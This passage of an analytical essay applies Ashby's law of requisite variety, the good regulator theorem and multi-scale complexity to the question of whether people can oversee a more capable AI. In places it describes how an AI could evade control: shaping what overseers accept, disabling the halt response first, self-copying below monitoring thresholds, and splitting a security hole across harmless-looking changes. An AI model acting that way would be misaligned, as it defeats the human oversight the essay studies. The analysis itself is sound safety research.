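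The prediction also relies on knowing the player's aim. If the stronger player had taken a bribe to lose, an observer who didn't know would predict the wrong result. In chess, the rules define winning, and players nearly always want to win. An AI's overseers have no such rules, so they need separate evidence that its aims are acceptable, and the law of requisite variety has no bearing on whether they are.

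### Control as reaching a set of world states

Chin and colleagues build an acceptable set into their definition of control. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. Keeping an office within 2°C of 20°C is a goal, and so is keeping a small business solvent, which a year's trading could achieve in many different ways. Their full definition of control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are "not a foregone conclusion".

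The qualifications exclude some odd cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a lottery honestly doesn't control the result, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win. How reliable a method must be depends on the context. For example, an engineer might require a machine to work 95% of the time.

On this definition, someone can control one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other, so they can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. If a driver loses control of a truck, the delivery company can send the goods in another truck. The company loses control of its deliveries only if something like a serious earthquake stops a large share of its drivers at once. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment.

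Their longest example is the *Titanic*. By their account, the ship could have lost four watertight compartments and probably still reached New York, but the iceberg ruptured five. The crew lost control of the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have arrived, late and cold. Instead, well over half of them died. Some survivors lost their belongings and arrived late but still achieved what they cared about most, which was to stay alive and get to America.

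The acceptable-set bound helps explain why control can survive in this way. Arriving on time aboard the ship is only one of many outcomes in which the passengers reach America alive. A larger set of acceptable outcomes generally requires fewer responses, but it still requires some, and the *Titanic* had too few lifeboats. Similarly, people might lose control of how an AI runs a warehouse but keep control of whether the town has food.

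Chin and colleagues do not always hold to this. In explaining requisite variety, they write that a system's effective variety "must meet the variety of the environment" if it is to be in control. This unqualified version of Ashby's law requires more than their own definition does, because a system that pursues a set of world states needs only enough variety to stay in the set.

### Redrawing the set

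They also count the ability to change goals as part of control. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another route, book a later flight, leave the next day or cancel the trip. Each change gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one, and a tourist who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday.

Ashby was less impressed by this kind of flexibility. He writes that a regulator facing a system too large for it can lower the standard of what is acceptable, but he calls this a "somewhat trivial solution". Any regulator can succeed this way. If the overseers in the nine-disturbance table accept all nine outcomes, they can use one response for every disturbance without regulating anything.

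The tourist's changes avoid this objection because they still serve something the tourist wanted from the start. Chin and colleagues describe changes that don't serve the original goal, as when a research community that set out to publish good research ends up trying to publish as many papers as possible. Suppose that an AI's overseers first treat any unauthorised access to outside computers as unacceptable and then, having failed to prevent it, object only to access that causes damage. They now need fewer responses, but nobody is any safer. Anyone who relies on the reply to premise 3 therefore has to justify the set of acceptable outcomes without appealing to what the overseers can manage.

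An AI may also influence that judgement. Chin and colleagues cite recommendation systems that feed people extreme material until some of those people's goals change. If an AI can change what people are willing to accept, it can make regulation look successful without changing its own behaviour.

### Reliable is not certain

Chin and colleagues hold that people can fail a good deal and still have control, but that control is never absolute. A shortage of variety is only one of their reasons. They also say that nobody can be certain of achieving a goal or guarantee that the loop of sensing, deciding and acting will work perfectly, and that people who work through others give up some control to them.

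This hardly matters for parcels, because a company that loses one can usually send another, but it matters a great deal if a bad outcome is permanent. Suppose that overseers have a 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in any one year, and that the years are independent. Their chance of avoiding it for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If their yearly chance is 99.9%, their twenty-year chance is about 98%.

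Ashby makes a similar distinction when he considers a regulator's whole record as a single grand outcome. Winning on one of three lottery tickets is a good record, but winning an acquittal in only one of three murder trials is a bad one, even though both consist of one good result and two bad ones. When every disturbance threatens death, a record is good only if every result is good. Ashby concludes that what counts as acceptable over a long period needs its own definition. An overseer who has defined acceptable conduct for an AI over a day would therefore still need to define it for a decade.

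### Specifying the bad set

Ashby's theory takes the set of acceptable outcomes as given. Before anyone can discuss regulation, he writes, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". His examples include a cat that must keep itself dry and a fish that must keep itself wet. The owner of a water bath can specify the acceptable set by naming two temperatures. For a capable AI, a complete list of the bad outcomes would be very long, because the AI could affect people's health, savings, infrastructure and politics, among much else.

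Overseers who leave even one harmful outcome out of the bad set may have too few responses to prevent harm. Suppose the overseers in the nine-disturbance table believe that outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable, but 2 is harmful. With responses 0, 3 and 6, their strategy gives outcome 2 for disturbances 2, 5 and 8, so they fail a third of the time if the disturbances are equally likely. To hold the outcome at 0 or 1, they would need at least 9/2 responses, which means five, and they have only three.

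Treating every doubtful outcome as bad protects against omissions, but it also shrinks the acceptable set and so raises the number of responses needed. If the same overseers have doubts about both outcomes 1 and 2, only 0 remains acceptable and they need all nine responses again. The reply to premise 3 is strongest when people can be confident that a large share of outcomes is harmless, and they may not have that confidence about a new and powerful technology.

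But a usable bad set does not have to be a written list. Chin and colleagues allow goals to be vague, and point out that an artist can aim to make a good picture and a university department can aim for new insights without defining either beforehand. People can often recognize a disaster they could not have described in advance, so they can regulate without a complete specification as long as somebody can judge each case in time.

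### Recognising a bad outcome

That judgement can fail even when the specification is clear. In another example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for delivering all their parcels within the day. It counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver can scan each parcel at the right door and then keep it. The company knows what it wants, but because it relies on the scans, it places an outcome the customer would consider bad in the acceptable set.

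A regulator can respond only to what it senses, so it enforces the set of outcomes that look acceptable, which may include many bad ones. Software gives an example closer to AI. The requirement that a program contain no hidden way in for an intruder is clear, and almost everyone who orders a program would agree to it. But a reviewer may read thousands of lines of code and still not know whether the program meets it.

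In anticipatory regulation, the overseers have to predict from the AI's action what would follow, because recognising a disaster afterwards is not enough. They need to distinguish actions that call for different responses, but they don't have to identify each action exactly, since knowing its kind may be enough.

### A response that works against everything

Halting the system seems to avoid most of this trouble. It adds a column to the nine-disturbance table in which every outcome is "off", which completely breaks the no-repeats restriction. If "off" is acceptable, m is 9 and the bound falls to a single response. The overseers can halt the system every time without needing to recognise anything. If halting works, this is a very strong reply to the claim that people cannot keep a more capable AI out of the bad set.

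A system that is always off, however, is of no use to anybody. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the overseers control the goal of avoiding catastrophe but not the goal of benefiting from the AI. They would do better to halt the system only when no gentler response works, which again requires variety. Let the acceptable outcomes be 0, 1, 2 and "off", with all nine disturbances equally likely.

| Responses besides halting | Disturbances under which the system keeps running | Share of the time it runs |
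|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | one third |
| 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | two thirds |
| 0, 3, 6 | all nine | always |

The outcome is acceptable in every row. Extra responses make the system more useful but, in this example, no safer. The law of requisite variety then describes a trade-off between how much people can let an AI do and how many ways they can respond to it. This conclusion is much weaker than the impossibility reading, but it still matters commercially, because a company whose overseers have few responses will be under pressure to let the system run when they ought to halt it.

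Being off isn't always acceptable either. A pilot cannot make an aircraft safe by shutting everything down in mid-air, and a hospital that relied on an AI to run its equipment could not assume that turning it off was harmless. As people come to depend on a system, being off may move from the acceptable set into the bad one, so that shutting the system down no longer prevents a bad outcome. Shutting it down also doesn't undo what it has already done.

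The overseers must also still have the response available when they need it. Ashby lists regulators that have lost some of their responses, including a man who has lost an arm and a ship whose rudder has stuck. Chin and colleagues describe two ways people might lose the ability to stop or redirect an AI. The system may have cost so much that its owners are unwilling to replace it. Or it may be running where its owners cannot turn it off, either somewhere far away or on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together.

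A repertoire that only just meets the bound is particularly easy to disable. If three responses deal with nine disturbances and each can deal with at most three, they cannot overlap, so losing any one of them leaves three disturbances unhandled. In the nine-disturbance table with outcomes 0, 1 and 2 acceptable, a regulator that loses response 6 can no longer deal with disturbances 3, 4 or 5, unless it has kept both responses 5 and 7 in reserve. Relying on a halt alone is even more fragile, because losing it leaves every disturbance unhandled. Accidents remove responses regardless of their importance, but an AI looking for gaps could start by disabling the halt.

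## Grouping disturbances that call for the same response

A regulator with enough responses still has to know which one to use. To do this, it only has to tell apart disturbances that require different responses, and it can treat those that call for the same response as one. This is an example of coarse-graining, or describing a system in less detail by treating several of its states as one. It is a reply to a defender of the impossibility reading, who could say that people will fail to choose the right response because nobody can follow everything a capable AI does.

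Suppose outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable in the nine-disturbance table and all nine disturbances are equally likely. Identifying the exact disturbance takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, but the bold strategy only requires R to sense whether it is in 0 to 2, 3 to 5 or 6 to 8, which takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If each disturbance came in a thousand variants that behaved alike, identifying the exact variant would take 13.1 bits, but choosing a response would still take 1.58 bits.

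However, the 1.58 bits must identify the disturbance's group, and the groups depend on which outcomes are acceptable. If the acceptable outcomes are 0, 3 and 6, the groups become {0, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 8}. A sensor built for the old groups still delivers 1.58 bits, but each of its reports now covers one disturbance from each new group. Any response R makes to a report works for only one of the three disturbances, so R succeeds a third of the time, as it could with no sensor.

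*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) builds the grouping into its statement of Ashby's law. It defines the environment, Y, as the set of states that require distinct behaviours from the system, X, so two states of the world that don't require different behaviours count as one state of Y. If each state of X corresponds to at most one state of Y, then H(Y|X) = 0, and so H(X) ≥ H(Y). This version has no buffering term K because Y already excludes whatever the environment absorbs. Premise 3, that each distinct action needs its own response, becomes true by definition. Counting an AI's possible actions is therefore not enough to apply the law to it, because one must first find out which actions require different responses.

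This sorting is less automatic than it seems from the definition. Suppose R can use any response from 0 to 8, and outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable. Disturbances 0 and 2 can share response 0, and disturbances 2 and 4 can share response 7, but no response works for both 0 and 4. Comparing disturbances in pairs therefore doesn't divide them into groups. Someone has to choose a set of responses and assign each disturbance to one of them, so the groups depend on the regulator's strategy as well as on the environment.

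### Raindrops and rocks

There is a physical reason to expect many disturbances to fall into a few groups. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) points out that specifying the state of a falling raindrop may take as much information as specifying that of a falling rock, but a person can ignore the raindrop. Air molecules hit us all the time, and we have to deal only with their large collective movements, such as high winds. The difference is one of scale, which the paper defines as the number of components that take part in a behaviour.

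They argue that a system can deflect fine-scale impacts without responding to them specifically, as long as the impacts cause only small fluctuations. It must meet large-scale changes with large-scale responses, but a coarse description may be enough to guide those responses. Someone looking for shelter from a gale needs to know roughly where the wind is coming from and how strong it is, not the velocity of each molecule.

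Allen and his co-authors present this as a correction to Ashby, whose examples they say require a unique reaction to each action of the environment. This is a little unfair to Ashby, who discussed the tortoise and extended the law to include K. But K is only a number of bits and doesn't indicate which disturbances the environment will absorb, whereas scale gives some guidance about that.

They also work out how much energy a large-scale bit can yield, using an imaginary engine called a Szilárd engine. A cylinder holds one atom, and a partition divides the cylinder in two. Someone who knows which half the atom is in can extract a fixed amount of energy, k_B T ln 2, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. With 1,000 independent cylinders, extracting all the energy takes 1,000 bits of knowledge. If the atoms are always on the same side in all 1,000, one bit is enough. Similarly,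 if 1,000 copies of an AI share a flaw, overseers may learn something about all of them from a single discovery about the flaw.

Using that bit can require extra machinery. If the atoms alternate between left and right along the row, one bit still gives the position of every atom, but the operator can no longer treat all the cylinders alike. To handle them with a single coherent action, the operator needs a mechanism that follows the alternation.

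In *Special Operations Forces*, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) apply the concept of scale to military organisation. They compare conventional armies to the body's nerves and muscles, which produce large coordinated movements, and special forces to the immune system, whose cells act locally and fairly independently. They write that the immune system cannot catch a baseball and the neuromuscular system cannot eliminate a bacterium. A robot built to catch the ball needs data on the ball's mass, position and path, but not on the vibrations of its atoms.

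Norman and Bar-Yam argue that a hierarchy suits large-scale tasks because it filters out detail on the way up and sends a unified decision back down to many people. The same filtering makes it bad at small-scale tasks, because it discards the details that local decisions need. A company board that receives a monthly summary of an AI's conduct might be able to decide whether to keep running the system, but it couldn't judge a single doubtful transaction. They argue from analogy and do not measure the variety of any army or immune system. Their paper gives a reason to divide oversight between people who see the whole and people who see the details, but it doesn't show how well the division would work.

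### The multi-scale law

If disturbances come at several scales, comparing the regulator's total complexity with the environment's may miss a mismatch at a particular scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a version of Ashby's law that compares the two at each scale. They measure complexity by Shannon information, so independent random behaviour counts as highly complex at the smallest scale, which it does not under Gershenson's measure.

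Their system X consists of components x₁, x₂ and so on, all the same size. Each component has a counterpart in the environment, y₁, y₂ and so on, whose states are the situations that require distinct responses from that component. The system matches its environment if H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every i, which means that no component uses the same state for two of these situations.

Their main example is a pair of thermostats in two rooms, each either on or off. Matching requires each thermostat to follow its own room. Suppose the rooms need heat independently and an electrician crosses the wires, so that each thermostat follows the other's room. The state of the pair still shows which rooms are cold, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the system passes the test for the whole. But it fails the test for the parts, and when only one room is cold, the heating comes on in the other.

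A complexity profile assigns an amount of information to each scale. To build one, start with the whole system as a single part and cut it in two. Then keep cutting one part at a time until every component stands alone. Let S(n) be the sum of the entropies of the parts when there are n of them, with S(0) = 0. The complexity at scale n is

C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1).

C(1) is the entropy of the whole system. At every larger scale, C(n) is the mutual information between the two pieces that the latest cut produced. Information the two pieces share is counted once in the sum of entropies before the cut and twice after it, so the sum rises by the amount they share.

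A system of two thermostats can be cut in only one way. If each room needs heat half the time and each thermostat is on half the time, the profiles in bits are as follows.

| | C(1) | C(2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thermostats that switch independently | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Thermostats that always switch together | 1 | 1 | 2 |

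The multi-scale law states that if X matches Y, then the system must have at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale:

C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) for every n.

This holds for any way of dividing the system into pieces, as long as the environment is divided in the same way. The proof uses the lemma that if two pieces of the system each determine their own counterpart in the environment, they must share at least as much information with each other as their counterparts do.

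Thermostats that always switch together cannot match rooms with independent needs, because they have one bit at scale 1 and the rooms have two. Ashby's original law already rules this out. It does not rule out pairing independent thermostats with rooms that always need heat together, because the thermostats have two bits in total and the rooms have only one. This pairing fails at scale 2, where the rooms have one bit and the thermostats have none. Half the time, the thermostats will heat only one of the two rooms.

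"Independently" here describes how the thermostats behave, whatever their wiring. If each thermostat senses its own room, the two are as correlated as the rooms are. Thermostats that behaved independently in correlated rooms would have to be responding to something else, such as a pair of random timers. The formalism describes only which states occur together, not what causes them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that nobody can assign probabilities to a system's states without specifying its environment. The human overseers of an AI therefore have no fixed complexity to compare with the AI's.

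### Coordination at the expense of detail

Every total in the table is two bits because of what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call the sum rule. Complexity added up over all scales equals the sum of the components' separate entropies:

Σ C(n) = Σ H(xᵢ).

When components coordinate, they gain complexity at large scales and lose the same amount at small ones. Another of their examples is a group of seven people, in which a leader has two subordinates and each of them has two more. Three variables describe each person's behaviour. If each variable is an even yes-or-no choice, the total is 21 bits. When everybody copies the leader exactly, the group has 3 bits at every scale from 1 to 7. If all seven act independently, it has 21 bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale.

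Suppose these seven people oversee an AI. If it produces seven unrelated streams of cases, each requiring three independent yes-or-no decisions, the copying group falls short by 18 bits at scale 1. In an emergency that requires all seven to make the same choices at once, the independent group has zero bits at scales 2 to 7. To handle both, an organisation has to give its members some freedom and some common instructions. It can still improve at every scale by hiring more people or giving each of them more options, because the sum rule keeps the total constant only while the components' individual behaviours stay the same.

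### More ways to prove a regulator inadequate

Considering scale lets overseers ignore small disturbances such as raindrops, but the multi-scale law can only provide evidence against their ability to control an AI. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam state that measures of multi-scale complexity can prove that a system cannot match its environment, but never that it does match, because a system with enough complexity at every scale may still respond in the wrong way. The stated aim of the new formalism is to make it possible to prove a mismatch in more cases.

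The number of tests rises quickly. There are 18 ways to split a system of four components into four parts, cutting one part in two at each step, and the inequality must hold at every scale in all 18. It must also hold for each subset of the components and its counterpart. Failing any one of these tests proves a mismatch.

The result of a test may depend on how one makes the cuts. Let four components each carry one bit, with x₁ and x₂ always equal and the others independent. If the first cut separates x₁ and x₃ from x₂ and x₄, it splits the equal pair, and the profile is 3, 1, 0, 0. If the first cut separates x₁ and x₂ from x₃ and x₄, and the next cut splits the equal pair, the profile is 3, 0, 1, 0. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that there is no single correct way to coarse-grain a system, though some ways show its structure much better than others. Someone trying to prove a mismatch can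 use any consistent way of cutting.

The law also corrects some earlier work that relied on scale. Adding components to a system can lower an older kind of complexity profile at large scales, so a system that copes perfectly well could score lower than its environment. Researchers had proved a multi-scale law for that profile only for systems made of independent blocks, with identical behaviour inside each block. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam list the analysis of special forces among several that implicitly applied the law beyond such systems.

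None of this makes the law a proof that AI cannot be controlled. A mismatch means that the system lacks a distinct response for some situation that requires one, and the tests apply only after somebody has sorted the environment's situations by the response they require. But anyone who argues that overseers can cope because they need only a coarse view has to accept that the overseers may then fail at a finer scale, even if they have plenty of variety in total.

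### Whether a regulator must model the system

The good regulator theorem, which Yampolskiy used to argue that control requires a model, seems to rule out coarse views. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system S, a regulator R and a set of outcomes Z that depend on both. The states of S have fixed probabilities, and R chooses a response to each state, perhaps partly at random. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's states.

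Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes uses a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. If it used the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and H(Z) would fall. This is impossible because H(Z) is already at its minimum. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without affecting H(Z), which leaves exactly one response for each state.

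Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "seen through a mapping". The mapping may send many states to the same response, so the model may greatly simplify the system. They mention the map of a subway system, on which only the connections need to be right. The bold strategy in the nine-disturbance table is also a model in this sense. With responses 0, 3 and 6 and equally likely disturbances, it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes and reduces nine disturbances to three responses.

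An overseer who always halts the AI is a more extreme case. If halting works, the outcome is always "off", so its entropy H(Z) is zero. The overseer's response is constant, and a constant is still a function of the AI's state, so the overseer counts as a model of the AI while knowing nothing about it. Yampolskiy may be right that people cannot model a superintelligence in detail, but the theorem doesn't require a detailed model.

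The title of Conant and Ashby's paper on the good regulator theorem refers to every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest optimal ones. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and dismiss the others as "unnecessarily complex". According to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper because it doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong explainer, also complains of misleading claims and odd notation.

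Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes two objections that matter more for AI. First, the proof assumes perfect information, because it lets the regulator respond directly to the true state of the system. An AI's overseers have only partial evidence of that state. Second, a regulator that only copies its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that the principle defines an internal model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one, so the principle is no evidence that an agent needs one.

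The commenter on Wentworth's post also objected that low entropy can mean a bad outcome, such as streets that are predictably full of garbage. Another commenter answered that Conant and Ashby had openly said that success would mean low entropy. Wentworth replied that one can choose the variable Z so that minimising its entropy amounts to pursuing any goal. That works in principle, but someone still has to build the goal into Z, and the 1970 paper doesn't do this.

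### A theorem that allows a trivial model

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace low entropy with a good set, like Ashby's acceptable set, and allow the agent to see only part of its environment. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint agent-environment states that the pair never leaves once it has entered.

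From this collection, Virgo and his co-authors construct "beliefs". When the agent is in state x, an observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with x. These beliefs change consistently, in the sense that after an action and an observation, the new set of possible states includes every state that the evidence leaves open. It may also include others, because the definition allows the agent to forget detail it no longer needs. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs of this kind, under which its goal is always satisfied. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones.

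The beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, yet it regulates the door, and under the theorem it can be described as having a single unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable states. At the other extreme, a detective has to eliminate suspects as evidence comes in to solve a case. Virgo and his co-authors therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that making a regulator must begin with making a model.

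The model that human overseers need may therefore be very simple or very detailed, depending on the task. Keeping a locked door between an AI and a laboratory takes only a simple model. Deciding whether the AI's research proposal is dangerous takes a much more detailed one, and a poor model there would probably mean poor regulation. Neither theorem determines which kind of task makes up most of oversight.

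### Being ready for more than one task

Wentworth also proves a limit on how far a regulator can simplify. His regulator receives information in two rounds. It must store a summary of the first round before it learns from the second which task, or "game", it faces. Suppose the regulator must act optimally and stores as little as possible. Suppose also that the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in its knowledge of the system would change the best strategy in at least one of them. The summary must then be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the first round of information. If some differences would never change the best strategy, the regulator doesn't need to store them.

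Grouping disturbances may save R no memory if R doesn't yet know which outcomes will be acceptable. In the nine-disturbance table, suppose R sees the disturbance in the morning, learns in the afternoon whether the acceptable outcomes are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 3, 6, and can then use any response from 0 to 8. Either task alone requires R to remember only which of three groups the disturbance was in, which takes 1.58 bits. For the first task, disturbances can share a group only if they fall within a run of three consecutive numbers, where 0 follows 8. For the second, they must differ by 3 or 6. No two disturbances meet both conditions, so R needs all nine groups, or 3.17 bits, to be ready for either task.

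Overseers of an AI that does one narrow job are like the regulator with one task. Overseers of a general-purpose system may learn only later which facts about it matter, because a detail that is irrelevant while it writes advertisements may be important once it manages a power grid. They don't need optimal results in every task, so Wentworth's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But the fewer groups they use, the more they rely on knowing their tasks in advance.

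### When the groups are few but hard to recognise

Even when the groups are fixed, working out which one a disturbance belongs to can be hard. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so there are only three groups. Nobody has worked out which group the starting position belongs to, even though the whole board is visible, because the calculation is too long. The law of requisite variety covers the number of bits in the answer but not the work required to find it.

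A regulator may also have to collect much more information than it uses. Suppose a disturbance consists of 1,000 switches, each on or off at random, and the right response depends only on whether the number that are on is odd or even. The disturbances fall into two groups, so choosing the response takes one bit. But R has to read all 1,000 switches to find that bit, because if it misses even one, it can do no better than guess.

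Allen and his co-authors describe a small system of the same kind. Any two of its three components are independent, so examining one reveals nothing about either of the others, but any two together determine the third. An overseer who reviews an AI's actions one by one could similarly miss a security hole opened by three software changes that are harmless separately, even if the AI did not intend to hide anything. Allen and his co-authors make a similar concession about their own measure of how useful a short description can be. It assumes the best possible description of each length, which may be difficult or impossible to find in practice.

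Finding good groups is also hard. Choosing the fewest responses that deal with every disturbance is what computer scientists call the set cover problem, and nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. Overseers can manage with more groups than the minimum, but they still have to know which response works for which disturbance. For an action that an AI has only just invented, nobody may know. Overseers could put all unfamiliar actions into one group and respond to any of them by halting the system. Recognising that an action is new may be much easier than judging what it will do, but a system that keeps inventing useful things would be halted much of the time.

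### Small actions with large effects

The argument from scale assumes that small-scale changes cause only small-scale fluctuations. This is usually true of air molecules and raindrops, but not of a spark that lands in a dry forest or a single bacterium that multiplies.

Allen and his co-authors acknowledge that causes at one scale can produce patterns at another. In a standard model of magnets, atoms interact only in neighbouring pairs, but order can spread over long distances. Oscillators that interact only in pairs can synchronise as a group. Norman and Bar-Yam base their case for special forces on this kind of growth. They argue that small disruptive forces can grow and set off crises far from where they began, and that by then any response large enough to stop them will also damage the surrounding society. They recommend acting while the threat is still small.

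For an AI, the obvious example is a program that copies itself. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours and more than a million after twenty. Overseers whose reports leave out anything on fewer than 1,000 computers would see nothing for more than nine hours. Their coarse description would be accurate in that nothing large was happening, but it would omit the first copy, which they could have deleted with one command.

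The overseers may not have to watch everything at the finest scale, where an AI's behaviour has the most variety and human attention runs out soonest. One response can deal with a whole group of small disturbances before any of them grows. Skin keeps out many kinds of bacteria without identifying any of them, and a rule that blocks all outgoing connections stops a self-copying program whatever its code looks like. Disturbances can be grouped by what they could become rather than by their current size, so a spark belongs with a forest fire.

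To group disturbances by their possible consequences, the overseers must predict those consequences. Long experience makes this easy for sparks. For a new kind of action by a capable AI, the prediction may be as hard as the chess problem, and a mistake could put a dangerous action in the group the overseers have decided to ignore.

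## Correcting errors after they appear

Overseers who misjudge an AI's action may still notice its effects and correct them. A driver in a crosswind steers back when the car drifts, without predicting each gust. If overseers can work the same way, they don't have to forecast everything an AI might do or prepare a response to each possibility.

### Reacting to the threat or to the damage

Ashby's game assumes that the regulator acts before the harm occurs. In chapter 12 of his book, he gives the example of a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. Regulators that are too slow for this can sometimes speed up. For example, nerve fibres develop myelin sheaths, which make signals travel faster, and merchants learn by cable that a ship with a perishable cargo is on its way.

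If R is still too slow, it has to get its information from the damage, as a thermostat does. Similarly, the body makes more red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen, whether the cause is heart disease or life at high altitude. Information about the disturbance reaches these regulators through the environment and the outcome, and some of it may be lost on the way.

People oversee software in both ways. A reviewer who reads an AI's code before anyone runs it is an anticipatory regulator, and a team that withdraws the code after users report faults is an error-controlled one. The team can restore the previous version without working out which of many possible mistakes the AI made.

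### Why error control is never perfect

Ashby argues that a regulator that corrects errors only after they appear cannot hold the outcome exactly constant. The regulator gets its information through the outcome, and a constant outcome carries no information, so the better it regulates, the less information it receives.

He also states the stronger result that R can achieve no regulation at all in the original game if its response depends only on the outcome. He leaves out the proof, which is short. In the nine-disturbance table, R needs response 0 to bring disturbance 0 to outcome 0, and response 6 to bring disturbance 3 to the same outcome. But R would see outcome 0 in both cases, so it could not give two different responses. The same is true of any two disturbances in any table that obeys the no-repeats restriction, so two disturbances can never share an outcome, and there are at least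 as many outcomes as disturbances.

This result applies to a single move, in which the response has to fit the outcome it helps produce. A thermostat makes many moves, and the temperature at one moment guides the heater at the next. Ashby adds that outcomes often lie along a scale. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it drinks halfway through, it suffers some discomfort but survives. The regulator lets small errors happen and uses the information in them to prevent large ones.

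### A worked example

Control theorists study this kind of regulation with a simple equation:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the error at step t, the distance of some quantity from its target, and a is the factor by which an error grows in one step without correction. R's correction is u(t), and w(t) is a new disturbance with any value between −W and W. R does not measure w(t). At each step it receives b bits about the current error, enough to distinguish 2^b cases.

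Suppose R knows that the error lies between −C and C. An observer divides this range into 2^b equal intervals and reports which one contains x. R then chooses the correction that would bring the middle of that interval to zero. The true error is at most C/2^b from the middle, so after one step of growth at most aC/2^b remains, and the new disturbance adds at most W. If 2^b is greater than a, R can keep the error permanently within

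W/(1 − a/2^b).

Sahai and Mitter work through an example in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* in which a is 3/2, W is 1/2 and R receives one bit, which shows only whether the error is positive. R subtracts 3/2 if the error is positive and adds 3/2 otherwise. The error then stays between −2 and 2, as the formula predicts.

If a is 2, one bit is not enough, because it can at best halve the range of possible errors. The next step doubles the range and the disturbance adds 2W, so the range grows by at least 2W every step. Even if the error starts at 0, the worst error after 100 steps is at least 100W.

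With two bits, R can hold the error within 2W. The four reports are −2W to −W, −W to 0, 0 to W, and W to 2W, and the matching corrections are +3W, +W, −W and −3W. For example, an error between W and 2W doubles to between 2W and 4W, and subtracting 3W leaves it between −W and W. The next disturbance can push it no further than 2W from zero. Four responses are therefore enough, even though w can take infinitely many values.

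More bits reduce the bound, but never below W, because the latest disturbance always arrives before R can detect its effect. An anticipatory regulator that detected each w in time could cancel it and hold the error at zero.

### Whether the law covers only anticipatory regulation

The law of requisite variety also applies to overseers who wait for errors and then correct them, although some summaries present it as a condition on anticipatory regulation alone. In Ashby's game, R acts before the outcome, but his entropy proof doesn't depend on the order of events. Ashby notes that the entropies of D, R and E obey the same algebra whatever the causal relations between them. Each of the three can also be a record of many steps.

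Suppose a is 2, the error starts at 0, and a fair coin decides at each step whether w is +1 or −1. R sees the error exactly and sets u to −2x, which cancels the old error and leaves only the latest toss. After the first step, the error is always +1 or −1. Without correction, it could reach 1,023 in ten steps. Either way, the record of errors contains one bit per step, because anyone who has the record and knows R's rule can work out every toss.

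So the law applies to error-controlled regulation. The regulator R has removed none of the disturbance's entropy, which agrees with Ashby's argument that error control leaves as many outcomes as disturbances. But R has kept the error about a thousand times smaller than it might have been. The law limits how constant the outcomes can be, but overseers mostly care how far they stray from the target.

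The argument from speed therefore needs errors that grow, and the amount of information required depends on how fast they grow.

### The data-rate theorem

In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues study the lowest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a system. By the data-rate theorem, R needs an average of more than log₂ a bits per step for the equation above when a is at least 1. One bit therefore fails when a is 2, since log₂ 2 is exactly 1.

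The earliest versions of the theorem covered a single quantity with bounded disturbances, as Kostina and Hassibi recount in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016). Tatikonda and Mitter then extended it to systems with many quantities, where R must exceed the sum of the logarithms of all growth factors above 1. Nair and Evans showed that the same rate is necessary and sufficient to keep the average squared error finite when disturbances are unbounded.

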